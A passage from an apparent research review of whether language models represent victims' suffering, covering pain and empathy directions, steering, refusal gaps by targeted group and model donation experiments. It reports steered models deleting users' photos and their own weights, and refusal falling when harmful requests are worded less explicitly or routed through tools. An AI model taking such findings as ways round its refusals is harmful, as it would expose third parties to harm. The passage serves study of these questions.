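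Comparing the template and free-text versions of the direction also weakens the case for a direction specific to one's own pain. The two versions are supposed to capture the same thing, but their average cosine across the 25 models was only 0.61. Changing who is in pain therefore changes the direction no more than changing the style of the sentences does. Who is in pain does affect the score, but mostly as a difference in degree along a shared direction.

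For the second claim, Ferrara put each of 20 insults and threats into three settings: the user says it to the assistant, the user is about to say it to a coworker, or the user's partner has said it to the user. He measured how far each scored above neutral requests in the same setting. Because this is a difference of differences, like the one in the toy calculation, the effect of merely mentioning a coworker should cancel out. The table gives the results in standard deviations of the neutral requests, at the late layer that the original direction came from. The last two columns are calculated from the average differences he reports.

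| Model | Aimed at the assistant | Aimed at the coworker | Aimed at the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.4 | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.7 | 24.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

Contrary to the release, the direction does respond to insults aimed at the model. But at this layer it responds more strongly when the same words would hurt someone else, which conflicts with the original claim that it responds to harm to the model and not to other people's suffering.

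Which party's harm scores highest depends on the layer. When Ferrara rebuilt the direction separately at every layer, harm to the assistant scored clearly higher than harm to the user or the coworker in 15 of 64 layers in Qwen2.5-32B, mostly early ones. It did so in 6 of 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 3 of 32 in Llama. At the middle layers that Tagliabue had suggested for this comparison, harm to the assistant scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B and roughly tied with harm to the coworker in the other two models. From the middle of each network onwards, harm to the coworker or the user scored higher than harm to the assistant in most layers.

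The two sets of results may differ because they involve different kinds of suffering. Ferrara's coworker faces an insult, whereas the suffering users in the 420 conversations have kidney stones or have lost a relative. A direction that responds mainly to verbal attack, whoever the target is, would score high for the coworker and low for the user with kidney stones. It would also fit the words the steered models produced, which were about worthlessness and failure and rarely about the body.

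The coworker in Ferrara's test is the clearest case in these studies of potential harm to a third party showing up in the activations. The wording of the attack stays the same, and the score changes with the person it would hurt. The test is small, with 20 sentences and one phrasing for each setting. The score's units also come from the neutral requests in each setting, so a setting whose neutral requests vary little would give inflated scores. Because the score rises for all three victims, a high score does not identify which of them is under attack.

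### What the pain direction does to choices

Tagliabue and colleagues also steered Qwen2.5 models along the pain direction while the models chose between two buttons. They had first fine-tuned the models to stop denying that they have feelings. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter version chose the first option in each pair.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
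|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Carry out a harmful request, or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |

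Strengthening the direction led the model to delete its own weights. If the direction worked as a warning of harm to the model, strengthening it should have made the model protect itself. Steering also made the model choose a button less often when the button was said to end its pain and harmed nobody, so the model was not seeking relief either.

Asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts, so its choices do not show that it had come to prefer harm. It still answered factual questions as accurately as before. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that steering disrupts the model's usual avoidance of harm. This happens whether the victim is the user or the model, so it does not show that the model represents the two separately.

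Ferrara found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B without the fine-tuning. With the pain direction applied, the model deleted the photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80% of trials, compared with 29% for sadness. Part of the effect is a shift towards whichever option comes first. In a version where the harmful button was described as bringing relief and the other as doing nothing, the model deleted the user's files in 67% of trials when the harmful button came first and in 9% when it came second.

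The direction may also behave differently when a conversation activates it than when steering does. In 140 conversations without steering, in which the user insulted, gaslit or dismissed the model, Tagliabue and colleagues offered the model a button that would delete the user's photos. The model never chose the button in 560 choices.

When Ferrara steered Qwen2.5-32B along the pain direction and asked it what had changed, its answers named pain in none of 2,880 trials, even though a probe on the activations just before the answer could tell pain from sadness almost perfectly. If a model's output doesn't mention a victim, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has no internal record of one.

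### Empathy directions

Three studies have found directions that separate empathic from unempathic text, which may relate more directly to other people's suffering. Their results differ on how much those directions control behaviour.

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, defines empathy as willingness to drop a task to help somebody. He had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo write 50 pairs of responses, with instructions to put human wellbeing first in one response and the task first in the other. In three small models, directions built from 35 of the pairs almost perfectly separated the two kinds of response in the other 15. Steering succeeded 65% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 62% in Phi-3-mini. In Dolphin, a version of Llama without safety training, steering to add empathy succeeded 94% of the time, but attempts to reduce it produced empty or repetitive output.

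One of Cadile's scenarios involves a third party. The model is collecting coins in a game when it encounters someone being harassed. Qwen kept collecting coins when steered one way and stepped in to help when steered the other way. The steering may have changed how Qwen responded to the victim, or it may only have made Qwen less focused on collecting coins. Cadile's measurements point towards the second explanation. Every completion he checked in Phi-3 scored below zero on the empathy direction, with the empathic ones closest to zero, and he suggests that the probe may measure a lack of focus on the task.

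The other two studies measure how empathic a reply sounds. Both use EPITOME, which rates supportive replies from 0 to 2 on each of three features: emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person is going through, and questions that explore it further. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering at a middle layer raised the intended feature in all three models tested. *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) concludes from similar experiments that readable directions give partial control at best.

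The two studies found similar effects on emotional reactions, the feature both measured most reliably. Jisun raised the score by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. Ha and colleagues raised it by 0.10 to 0.24 in Qwen and by 0.07 to 0.08 in Llama, depending on the strength of steering. The studies reached different verdicts because Ha and colleagues asked whether the score moved in the right direction, while Jisun compared the change with the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral messages. The change was 26% of that gap in Qwen, 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma-2-9B.

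Both studies had trouble measuring interpretations, the feature closest to understanding another person's situation. Ha and colleagues reported large gains on an automatic classifier, but scores from a second judge showed none in Qwen. Jisun found that the classifier could not reliably distinguish deeper from shallower understanding in equally warm replies, and so treats the effect of steering on this feature as unmeasurable. The directions also interfere with one another. Steering Llama to ask more questions raised its score for questions by 0.57 but lowered its score for emotional reactions by 0.23.

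Expressed empathy is a property of the reply, and it is directed at the user who wrote in for support. A model could express warm concern for a user while helping that user hurt someone else. Controlling these empathy directions more precisely would not show that a model represents third parties.

### From suffering to roles

Neither the suffering studies nor the role studies tested whether models infer suffering from what one person does to another. Sofroniew and colleagues showed that Claude retrieves the right person's emotion, but the text stated each emotion. Dawlah and colleagues showed that models register who acted on whom, but used harmless verbs such as "treats". To represent Ben as the victim in "Ana poisons Ben", a model has to combine the verb's meaning with Ben's role to infer that he is in danger, because no word in the sentence describes his condition.

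The Tylenol test suggests that models can make part of this inference, since the "terrified" vector rose for a user who felt fine. A combined experiment could apply the same method to Ana and Ben, using a prompt that describes the poisoning and then mentions both people again in a neutral sentence. Researchers would check whether the vector rises at Ben's name and not at Ana's. The pattern should reverse when the two swap roles. If the vector rose equally at both names, that would indicate only that the scene is frightening.

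Patching could then test whether the model uses this information. Researchers would copy the activation at Ben's second mention from the version where he is the poisoner into the version where he is the victim, and check whether the model's answers about who needs help change. Those answers are a better first target than refusal, because a model should refuse to help with the poisoning whichever of the two is the victim.

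### Links to refusal

Little evidence connects any of these signals to refusal. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the "anger" vector was active when a user asked how to increase engagement among young, lower-income players who were already spending heavily on a game's chance-based features. It stayed active while the model reasoned that these players were vulnerable and listed how they might lose money, and it was somewhat weaker during the refusal. In transcripts from the model's training, it was also active when the model refused to design features that would addict children.

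The victims are prominent in both cases, but so is a user who wants to exploit them, and anger could be a response to either. The anger vector was also only observed to be active around a refusal, and whether it contributed was not tested. Sofroniew and colleagues cite earlier work by Zou and others in which steering with emotion directions changed refusal rates. This shows that emotion can influence refusal, but not that the emotion concerned a victim.

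The last row of the button table is the most direct measurement. Steering Qwen2.5-32B along the pain direction raised the rate at which it carried out a harmful request from 9% to 60%. Most of that rise is not specific to pain, since steering along random directions raised the rate to 41% and steering along the sadness direction raised it to 58%. If the model declined because it registered suffering, one would also expect steering along the pain direction to lower the rate.

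Ferrara tested whether the pain direction is geometrically related to the direction separating 20 mild requests that assistants commonly decline from 20 matched harmless ones. The cosine was at most 0.05 in Llama and 0.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, slightly above the values for random directions. Adding the pain direction to harmless requests moved them towards the commonly declined ones about as little as adding a random direction did. He did not check whether the models refused the 20 requests, so the direction separating the two sets may not be the models' refusal direction.

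## Experiments that change who the victim is

The experiments in this section change who a request would harm while keeping the requested act the same. For example, researchers might ask a model for insults about Mexicans and, separately, for insults about the French. If it refuses one request and answers the other, something about the victims has affected its decision. These experiments examine replies rather than activations, but most of them vary the affected person more directly than studies of harm in general do.

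### Refusals by targeted group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, adapted 800 templates from WildGuardMix, a collection of mostly synthetic test prompts. Each template asks for harmful text about a group and has a blank for the group's name. Filling each blank with each of 41 group names gave 32,800 requests. The researchers sent these to three models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran Gemini both with and without its adjustable safety filter. They sorted the replies into refusals, partial refusals (which do the task but add a disclaimer) and compliance.

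| Attribute | Groups with the most refusals | Groups with the fewest refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, the French |
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists |
| Sexual orientation | Differs between models | Heterosexuals |

The differences were statistically significant for every model and attribute except gender in GPT-4o. Their size is easier to judge from Cramér's V, which measures how strongly the targeted group predicts the type of reply, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect one). If a model refused 60% of requests about one group and 40% of requests about another, and answered the rest, V would be 0.2. The chi-square statistics that Khorramrouz and Levy report imply these values:

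| Model | Gender | Sexual orientation | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter off | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, filter on | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The values for religion run from about 0.13 to 0.28, so the victim's group affects the reply but is far from determining it. These figures include some noise, because the automatic sorting often confused partial refusals with compliance, though it matched human annotators almost perfectly on full refusals. In Gemini, the gaps were larger with the filter on, so some of the selectivity may come from the filter rather than the language model, although each configuration ran only once.

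Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combinations of groups, such as "Mexican men". Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that models rarely protected often raised the refusal rate substantially. Adding "men" to a nationality with many refusals usually gave a rate between the one for that nationality and the one for men. A model that refused whenever it detected a word from a fixed list would treat Mexican men the same as Mexicans, so models seem to respond to the rest of the description too.

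The models may treat some groups as more vulnerable and refuse in order to protect them. Or safety training may contain more examples of hostility towards Jews than towards Taoists, and the models may have simply learned to refuse requests that resemble those examples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it did not measure whether the harm would be worse for some groups. A better test would describe an invented group as persecuted in one version and powerful in another, since no training example could have mentioned the group.

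The targeted group is the victim in every request. A model might refuse just as often if that group were doing the insulting. Showing that the victim's role matters would require pairs of requests in which two groups swap roles, as in "Ana poisons Ben" and "Ben poisons Ana".

### The reasons models give

The text of a model's refusal might show whether the victim was a factor in the decision. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies using a codebook they had first tested on human coders. The models refused 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

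The ethical category covers harm, coercion, impropriety and illegality, so "this would injure your colleague" and "this is against the law" both count. The codebook has no separate code for mentioning a victim. The 70% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of refusals that mainly cite harm to somebody, and the true share could be much lower.

The codebook's empathy code covers only concern for the user. In one example, a user asked how to paralyse somebody with a knife. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused, then encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. Empathy was most common in refusals about suicide and self-harm, where the user is the affected person. Even there, about 40% of refusals also described the request as wrong.

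A victim's identity can affect whether a model refuses even when the refusal doesn't mention the victim. In Khorramrouz and Levy's experiment, the targeted nationality and religion affected how often GPT-4o refused, although it gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, most of which were the same stock sentence.

### The identifiable victim effect in people

The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described person than to a group described by statistics. In a 2005 experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked about 110 people how much they would contribute to the treatment of sick children. Identifying details raised the average offer for a single child by 47% but lowered the average offer for a group of eight children by 34%.

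Later evidence has been much weaker. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans. Neither identifying the child nor changing the number of children made a detectable difference, but participants tended to offer more for victims from their own group. Majumder and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of 41 effects by Lee and Feeley, which found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identification and giving. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and corrected for publication bias, the estimate fell to 0.002.

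A language model could show the effect even if people barely do. Its training text includes charity appeals built around one child, as well as many articles that present the effect as established fact.

### Donations by language models

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten experiments on 16 models and collected 51,955 usable replies. In the basic experiment, Raiyan tells the model that it has earned $5 for completing a survey and may donate any whole number of dollars to Save the Children. One version of the prompt describes a hungry child, such as Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. The other gives figures for food shortages that affect millions of people.

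The size of the effect is Cohen's d:

d = (average donation for the described child − average donation for the statistics) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of donations within each version. The averages were $4.06 and $3.79 and the spread was about $1.22, so d is 0.27/1.22, or 0.22. The human correlation of 0.05 is equivalent to a d of about 0.10. The models differed widely:

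| Model | Described child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
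| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

These numbers are less reliable than the total of 51,955 suggests. The figures for individual models, and apparently the 0.22 as well, come from about half of the 3,726 replies in this experiment. An appendix covering all 3,726 gives a d of 0.24 when the models ran with almost no randomness and 0.10 when they ran with more. The combined d is about 0.13, close to the human figure.

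The replies are also far from independent. Each version of the appeal had five variants, and the models answered each variant up to ten times with random sampling. For almost every model, the average donations are exact multiples of $0.20, as they would be if the model gave the same answer every time it saw a given variant. If so, the experiment effectively has about five observations per model and version instead of 50, and its significance tests overstate the strength of the evidence.

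The results at the extremes of the range are especially unstable. Kimi's result rests on 35 replies. GPT-5.2 gave more to the described child when its replies were generated with almost no randomness (d = 0.44), but much less when they were sampled (d = −1.57). GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite reversal. Raiyan sorts the models into types such as "hyper-empathic" and "rationally inverted", but a model whose type changes with a sampling setting does not have a stable attitude to identified victims.

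### Ceilings and the effect of instruction tuning

Raiyan argues that training on human feedback amplifies the effect, mainly from a comparison of two Llama 3 70B models. The value of d rises from 0.47 in the base model, which has only been pretrained, to 1.38 in the instruction-tuned model, but the gaps in dollars are similar, at $0.86 and $0.99. Most of the rise in d comes from a smaller denominator, the spread, which is about $1.83 for the base model and $0.72 for the tuned one when calculated by dividing each gap by its d.

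The $5 limit explains part of this smaller spread. The tuned model gave $5 every time it read about a described child, so those donations did not vary. The limit might also hide a larger effect, since the model could not give more than $5. We therefore can't tell from this pair whether tuning made the model more responsive to a described victim. The smaller Llama pair doesn't help either, because the tuned version gave $5 to everyone and the base version produced few usable replies.

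When donations vary little, d can also exaggerate differences in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.6 donated an average of five cents less to the described child, which gave a d of −0.30.

### What else differs between the appeals

The two appeals differ in what they promise as well as in how they describe the victims. Rokia's appeal promises that the money will go to her and improve her life, and that the charity will help feed and educate her. The statistical appeal lists shortages in four countries and makes no such promises. A model that estimated how much good $5 would do could therefore favor Rokia's appeal without being influenced by her name or her story.

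In most of the experiments, the prompt also told the model to act as a study participant and answer "as a person would". The appeals closely follow a famous 2007 experiment, including Rokia's name. When Raiyan asked the models about the identifiable victim effect, they recognised it about 95% of the time. So a model could produce the effect by predicting how a human participant in that study would behave.

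Telling the models that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics did not remove the effect. Donations to the described child stayed the same, while donations for the statistical victims fell by $0.18. In another experiment, the models had $5 to divide between Rokia and a fund for the wider crisis, and they gave her $2.47 on average and the fund $1.28. The preference for Rokia therefore doesn't depend on seeing her appeal alone.

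The size of the effect also depends on the materials. In an experiment about medical treatment, the models gave about $1 more when they read about one child than when they read statistics (d close to 1.1). The experiment also varied where the child lived. Donations averaged $4.08 for Emily, from Appalachia in the United States, and $3.80 for Rokia. Refusals showed a different pattern, with models protecting Americans least. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models, the children's stories differ slightly, and one model, GPT-OSS-20B, produced much of the gap. But it is a reason to doubt that a single internal ranking of victims determines both donations and refusals.

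### Reasoning step by step

According to the 2007 study, thinking carefully makes people give less to identified victims. Raiyan tested whether the same is true of models by adding one of three instructions to the prompt.

| Instruction | Described child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Think step by step | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
| Think about the victims' feelings | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
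| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

Step-by-step reasoning increased the effect. Raiyan proposes that each step of the model's reasoning adds to the emotional pull of the story, but did not analyse the reasoning. The results in the table are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. If emotion builds up from step to step, an instruction to dwell on the victims' suffering should widen the gap most, but it raised donations to both kinds of victim and produced a smaller gap than the supposedly neutral instruction.

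That instruction was also leading, because it asked the model to consider the impact of its donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. Only Rokia's appeal describes an impact, so a model following the instruction might favour her for that reason. A test of plain step-by-step reasoning would leave these hints out.

### More victims, and more detail about them

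Another experiment varied the number of hungry children from one to three million. Average donations fell 28%, from $3.29 to $2.38. Raiyan compares this to psychophysical numbing, in which people become less sensitive to each additional victim as the total grows.

The single child in this experiment is identified as Amara, aged six, while the larger groups are described only by their size, so comparing one child with many changes both the number of victims and whether they are identified. It is also unclear what an unbiased donor should do. Five dollars buys about the same amount of food whether one child is hungry or three million are, so giving the same amount each time would be reasonable. Giving less when more children are hungry is harder to justify, unless the donor assumes that a small gift is wasted on a large crisis. The number of victims explained only about 6% of the variation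 in donations, and some models' donations did not change with it at all.

In a cleaner comparison, the prompt describes either one sick child or eight, with the same amount of detail about each. With full descriptions, the models gave $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. With no identifying details, they gave $3.33 and $3.13. Details raised donations to groups slightly more than donations to individuals, unlike in Kogut and Ritov's original experiment. Raiyan calls the equal donations "perfect quantity neglect", but the $5 limit on donations makes equality more likely, because a model that already gives $5 for one child can't give more for eight.

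The full descriptions also contain medical information. Rokia's includes her weight of 28 pounds and states that this is far below what is healthy for her age. The version without details mentions severe malnutrition but gives no figure. Stronger evidence of severity could explain some of the rise in donations.

A further experiment added details about one child in stages: age, gender, name, home and finally a full story. The largest increase in donations, $0.38, came from changing "a child" to "a 7-year-old child". The paper's main text gives the starting point as "a person"; if that is correct, this step also changed a possible adult into a child. Either way, age suggests vulnerability but does little to identify anyone. Adding gender, name and home, which narrow down who the child is, lowered donations to $3.27, and the full story then raised them to $3.62.

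Raiyan suggests that a list of personal details makes the child seem like a data point, but the experiment did not test this. The simplest reading is that identifying the child did not by itself make the models more generous. Donations rose when the text made the child seem more vulnerable or told a story about them, but not when it gave a name without a story. This suggests that information about a victim's condition is more likely to influence the models than information about who the victim is.

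The models also rated their own distress and empathy, and the distress ratings statistically accounted for about 27% of the effect of identification on donations. This does not show that anything like distress caused the donations, because the models had to state the donation before the ratings and may have chosen ratings to match it. Raiyan notes that emotion vectors like those in Claude Sonnet 4.5 might mediate the effect, but testing this would require access to the activations.

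### A negotiation in which the framing made no difference

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) found no identifiable victim effect when one model asked another for money. In each of 1,049 games among 15 agents, a requester tried to raise money for a cause from a holder with $100. In half of the games, the requester was prompted to speak for one identifiable person in need, and in the other half for a group in a humanitarian crisis.

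Models holding the money gave 19.8% of it when the appeal was for one person and 22.0% when it was for a group (d = −0.07). Sadab and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is small rather than just undetected, and ruled out effects larger than 0.2 in either direction. Differences between models explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, while the framing of the appeal explained about 0.1%.

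Unlike in Raiyan's design, the framing only partly controlled what the requesters wrote. They named a protagonist in 80% of turns when speaking for one person, but also in 44% of turns when speaking for a group. The framing therefore changed whether a victim had a name in only about 36% of turns. If naming a victim had an effect of 0.22, the framing should have an effect of roughly 0.36 × 0.22, or 0.08. The study's upper limit for an effect in this direction is 0.03, so this dilution alone does not explain the result.

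Technical failures may account for the rest. In 35 of the games with a single victim, one requester's connection failed on the first turn, and Sadab and colleagues recorded the holder as giving nothing. Excluding these games would raise the average for a single victim from 19.8% to about 21.2%, and the upper limit to about 0.08. The negotiation result would then be barely compatible with an average effect as large as Raiyan reports.

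The holders' instructions could also have hidden an effect. The prompt told them to keep as much money as possible, and they gave nothing in 47% of games. A holder that refuses every request will not respond to the victim's description, just as a donor that always gives $5 will not. Holders also had to write private reasoning before each reply. Sadab and colleagues suggest that this may have suppressed the effect, though Raiyan's step-by-step instruction increased it.

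The studies also make different comparisons. In the negotiations, another model pleads for either one person or a group, whereas Raiyan's basic experiment compares a child's story with statistics. Raiyan's comparison of one described child with eight is the closest match to the negotiations, and in these comparisons neither study found that models gave more for one victim. The evidence that models favour a described individual comes mainly from prompts that contrast a story with a list of statistics, ask the model to answer as a person would, and give it no reason to keep the money.

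### Judging the victim's character

Victimhood can also affect how a model judges a person. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested for the "virtuous victim effect", in which people see somebody as more moral after that person has been wronged. In one version of a scenario, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it. In the other, the classmate breaks it. Lucia behaves the same way in both, so her character should receive the same rating.

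All five models rated Lucia as more moral when the classmate broke her iPad. On a nine-point scale, the increase ranged from 0.5 points in DeepSeek V3.1 to 1.9 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. People in an earlier study raised their ratings by 0.5. Each model gave only ten replies per version, so the differences between models are uncertain.

This experiment tests victimhood more directly than the donation studies do, because it keeps the person the same and changes whether somebody wrongs her. But a sad event in the story might lead a model to write more kindly about everyone in it. One control would be a version in which the classmate breaks her own iPad and the model still rates Lucia. If Lucia's rating rose only when she suffered the loss, the models would have to be distinguishing the victim from a bystander.

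Liu also used a more serious scenario, in which a man sexually assaults a woman after a party. People tend to rate the victim lower if she had at first agreed to intimacy, by about 0.9 points in the earlier study. The models showed no such difference, but only the two versions of ChatGPT 5 rated both kinds of victim. They gave both kinds the maximum score of nine, so the scale's upper limit could have hidden a difference.

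The other three models gave no usable ratings of the victim who never consented. DeepSeek and Gemini did rate the victim who had consented at first, even though both versions describe an assault. Refusing protected nobody here, because the prompt only asked the models to judge the victim's character. The models most likely reacted to the topic or the wording.

A model's sympathy for a victim therefore may not match its refusals, so donations and ratings are limited evidence of how it handles harmful requests. A model might give $5 to Rokia and still help a user defraud her family, or give her nothing and refuse to help with the fraud. It is also unclear what causes the donations and ratings. A representation of Rokia's suffering, a prediction of what a human participant would do, and a learned association between children's stories and generosity could all lead to the same $5. To separate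 these possibilities, researchers would need to change the victim in a harmful request, patch the activations at the words describing the victim, and check whether the refusal changes.

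## Abstract and de-personalised wording of requests

De-personalised wording of a harmful request keeps the harmful act but omits the people it would hurt or describes them vaguely, while abstract wording describes the act itself in more general terms. If refusals depend on a representation of the victim, models should refuse less often when the request does not mention the victim. But fewer refusals would not be enough to show this dependence, because a model that responds only to harm in general could also refuse less often.

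### Two explanations for a fall in refusal

Abstract wording may weaken the model's internal harm signal. Alternatively, the signal may stay intact but no longer lead the model to refuse, which is possible because harm and refusal are at least partly separate signals.

Suppose a model gives the personal version of a request a harm score of 10 and refuses anything above 8. It would answer the abstract version if that version scored 7, or if it also scored 10 but the refusal threshold for abstract requests was 12. Researchers can use probes and patching to distinguish these cases.

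| Test | If the harm signal weakens | If refusal stops responding to it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score of the abstract version | Lower than for the personal version | About the same |
| Refusal rate among requests with equal harm scores | About the same for both wordings | Lower for abstract wording |
| Patching the harm signal from the personal version into the abstract one | Refusal returns | Refusal barely changes |

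The probe has to measure the strength of the harm signal, because its accuracy can stay the same when the signal weakens. Suppose harmless requests score 2, the personal version of a harmful request scores 10, and the abstract version scores 7. A probe with a cut-off of 5 classifies both versions correctly, even if the drop from 10 to 7 is what made the model answer. For the patching test, researchers should copy only the part of the activation along the harm direction, so that they don't also copy information about the victim and the sentence form. They should not raise it above its level in the personal version, since a score of 13 would make the model refuse under either explanation.

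Both explanations can be partly right. In an invented example, a model refuses 80% of requests with personal wording and 50% with abstract wording. Restoring the harm signal in the abstract versions brings refusal to 60%. The share of the gap that the weakened signal explains is then

(60 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1/3

The other 20 points come from something else, such as a higher cut-off or harm information that the chosen direction misses. If a random change of the same size had raised refusal to 54%, only 6 of the 30 points would be specific to harm.

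A weaker harm score may also mean only that the victim is missing. In the toy table, comparing harmful and harmless requests that all mention a person gave the direction (3,0,2). Scoring the averages along it gives

- harmful, with a person: 4×3 + 3×0 + 2×2 = 16
- harmful, without a person: 4×3 + 1×0 + 0×2 = 12

The score falls by a quarter, although the measure of general harm is 4 in both cases. Researchers would have to restore general harm and the victim component separately to find out which one affects refusal.

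### Evidence that the harm signal weakens

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compares 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness while keeping the intent the same. As the wording became less explicit, Gemma-4-31B-IT refused less often and its harm signal at the end of the instruction weakened. For the 344 requests that the model refused in the most explicit version but answered in a softer one, the signal fell by 3.8 times its standard deviation across ordinary harmless requests.

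In the same units, the signal averaged 1.2 to 1.5 at every level of explicitness for requests that Gemma answered, and 3.1 to 4.9 for those it refused. A fixed cut-off between these ranges would produce roughly this pattern, as the first explanation predicts. But Karne did not change the signal inside Gemma to see whether refusal returned.

Karne ran a steering test on Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. Steering it towards explicit wording made it flag many more requests. About half of the effect remained after Karne removed the harm component from the steering direction, and a direction built from harmless requests worked nearly as well. At least in this classifier, explicitness can therefore affect the verdict without passing through the measured harm signal. The rewrites varied how openly a request stated its aim, but did not systematically remove the victim.

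Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer a conjecture about victims in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*. They used an automated tool to list the neurons active on 54 moral prompts, rank them by activity and describe what each responds to. For each type of prompt, about 5% of the descriptions concerned ethics. The first ethics-related neuron typically ranked third in variants of the trolley problem, where the choice is between one life and five, and ninth in role-play scenarios and in a mixed set of dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself.

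Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a concrete choice about harm to identifiable people, rather than moral vocabulary, makes ethics-related activity more prominent. If so, abstract wording might make it less prominent. But the prompt sets differ in topic as well as concreteness, and a neuron's rank does not show that the neuron affects the answer.

Abstract vocabulary may have little effect by itself. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), models argued about moral dilemmas and rated how acceptable an action was. The concreteness of the words in their arguments barely correlated with the ratings (between −0.04 and 0.08). A focus on harm correlated modestly with lower acceptability (−0.16 to −0.19). Concreteness varied little between arguments, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The study also measured the wording of the models' own arguments rather than of users'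 requests.

### Evidence that refusal stops responding

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann et al., 2026) found that a harm probe stayed about 70% accurate across sentence forms, while refusal rates varied widely. This does not contradict Karne's result, because accuracy can stay the same while the signal weakens.

A comparison at equal harm scores is more informative, and *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) makes one for a different change of setting. Eight models received the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could use software tools to carry them out. Refusal fell in every model in the tool setting, by 16 to 84 percentage points. The harm signal remained easy to read in both settings, but it had to be much stronger before the models refused in the tool setting.

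In seven of the eight models, Rodríguez and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed most to the harm signal in each setting. Disabling a setting's own neurons weakened its signal more than disabling the other setting's neurons did, so the models may compute harm differently in the two settings even though the signal is readable in both. The result shows that refusal can become less responsive to a harm signal that is still present, but the requests were equally abstract in both settings.

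### Recognising scientific misconduct

Scientific misconduct often has diffuse victims, such as the readers of a falsified paper or the patients whose treatment relies on it. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models on requests for help with such misconduct. When asked directly, the models classified helping as misconduct for 91% of the most covertly worded requests, but they refused only 33% of the same requests when asked to carry them out.

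The models seem to have a harm signal that doesn't lead them to refuse, but a weakened signal could also explain this result. Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge that they asked for the judgment in a separate conversation, so the models may not have made it while responding to the original request. The question may also have drawn the models' attention to the misconduct. The models called about a quarter of the harmless requests misconduct but refused only 2% of them, so part of the gap between judgments and refusals comes from a lower threshold for calling a request misconduct than for refusing it.

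The researchers then had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite requests, changing one feature at a time. They kept 116 rewrites that passed their checks, and the models recognised at least 94% of these as misconduct.

| Change to the request | Number of rewrites | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|
| From asking for an action to asking whether it is acceptable | 32 | 52% | 88% |
| Stating the facts that the result would hide | 32 | 49% | 65% |
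| Stating what the user stands to gain | 39 | 55% | 63% |
| Replacing a deceptive aim with an innocuous one | 13 | 44% | 41% |

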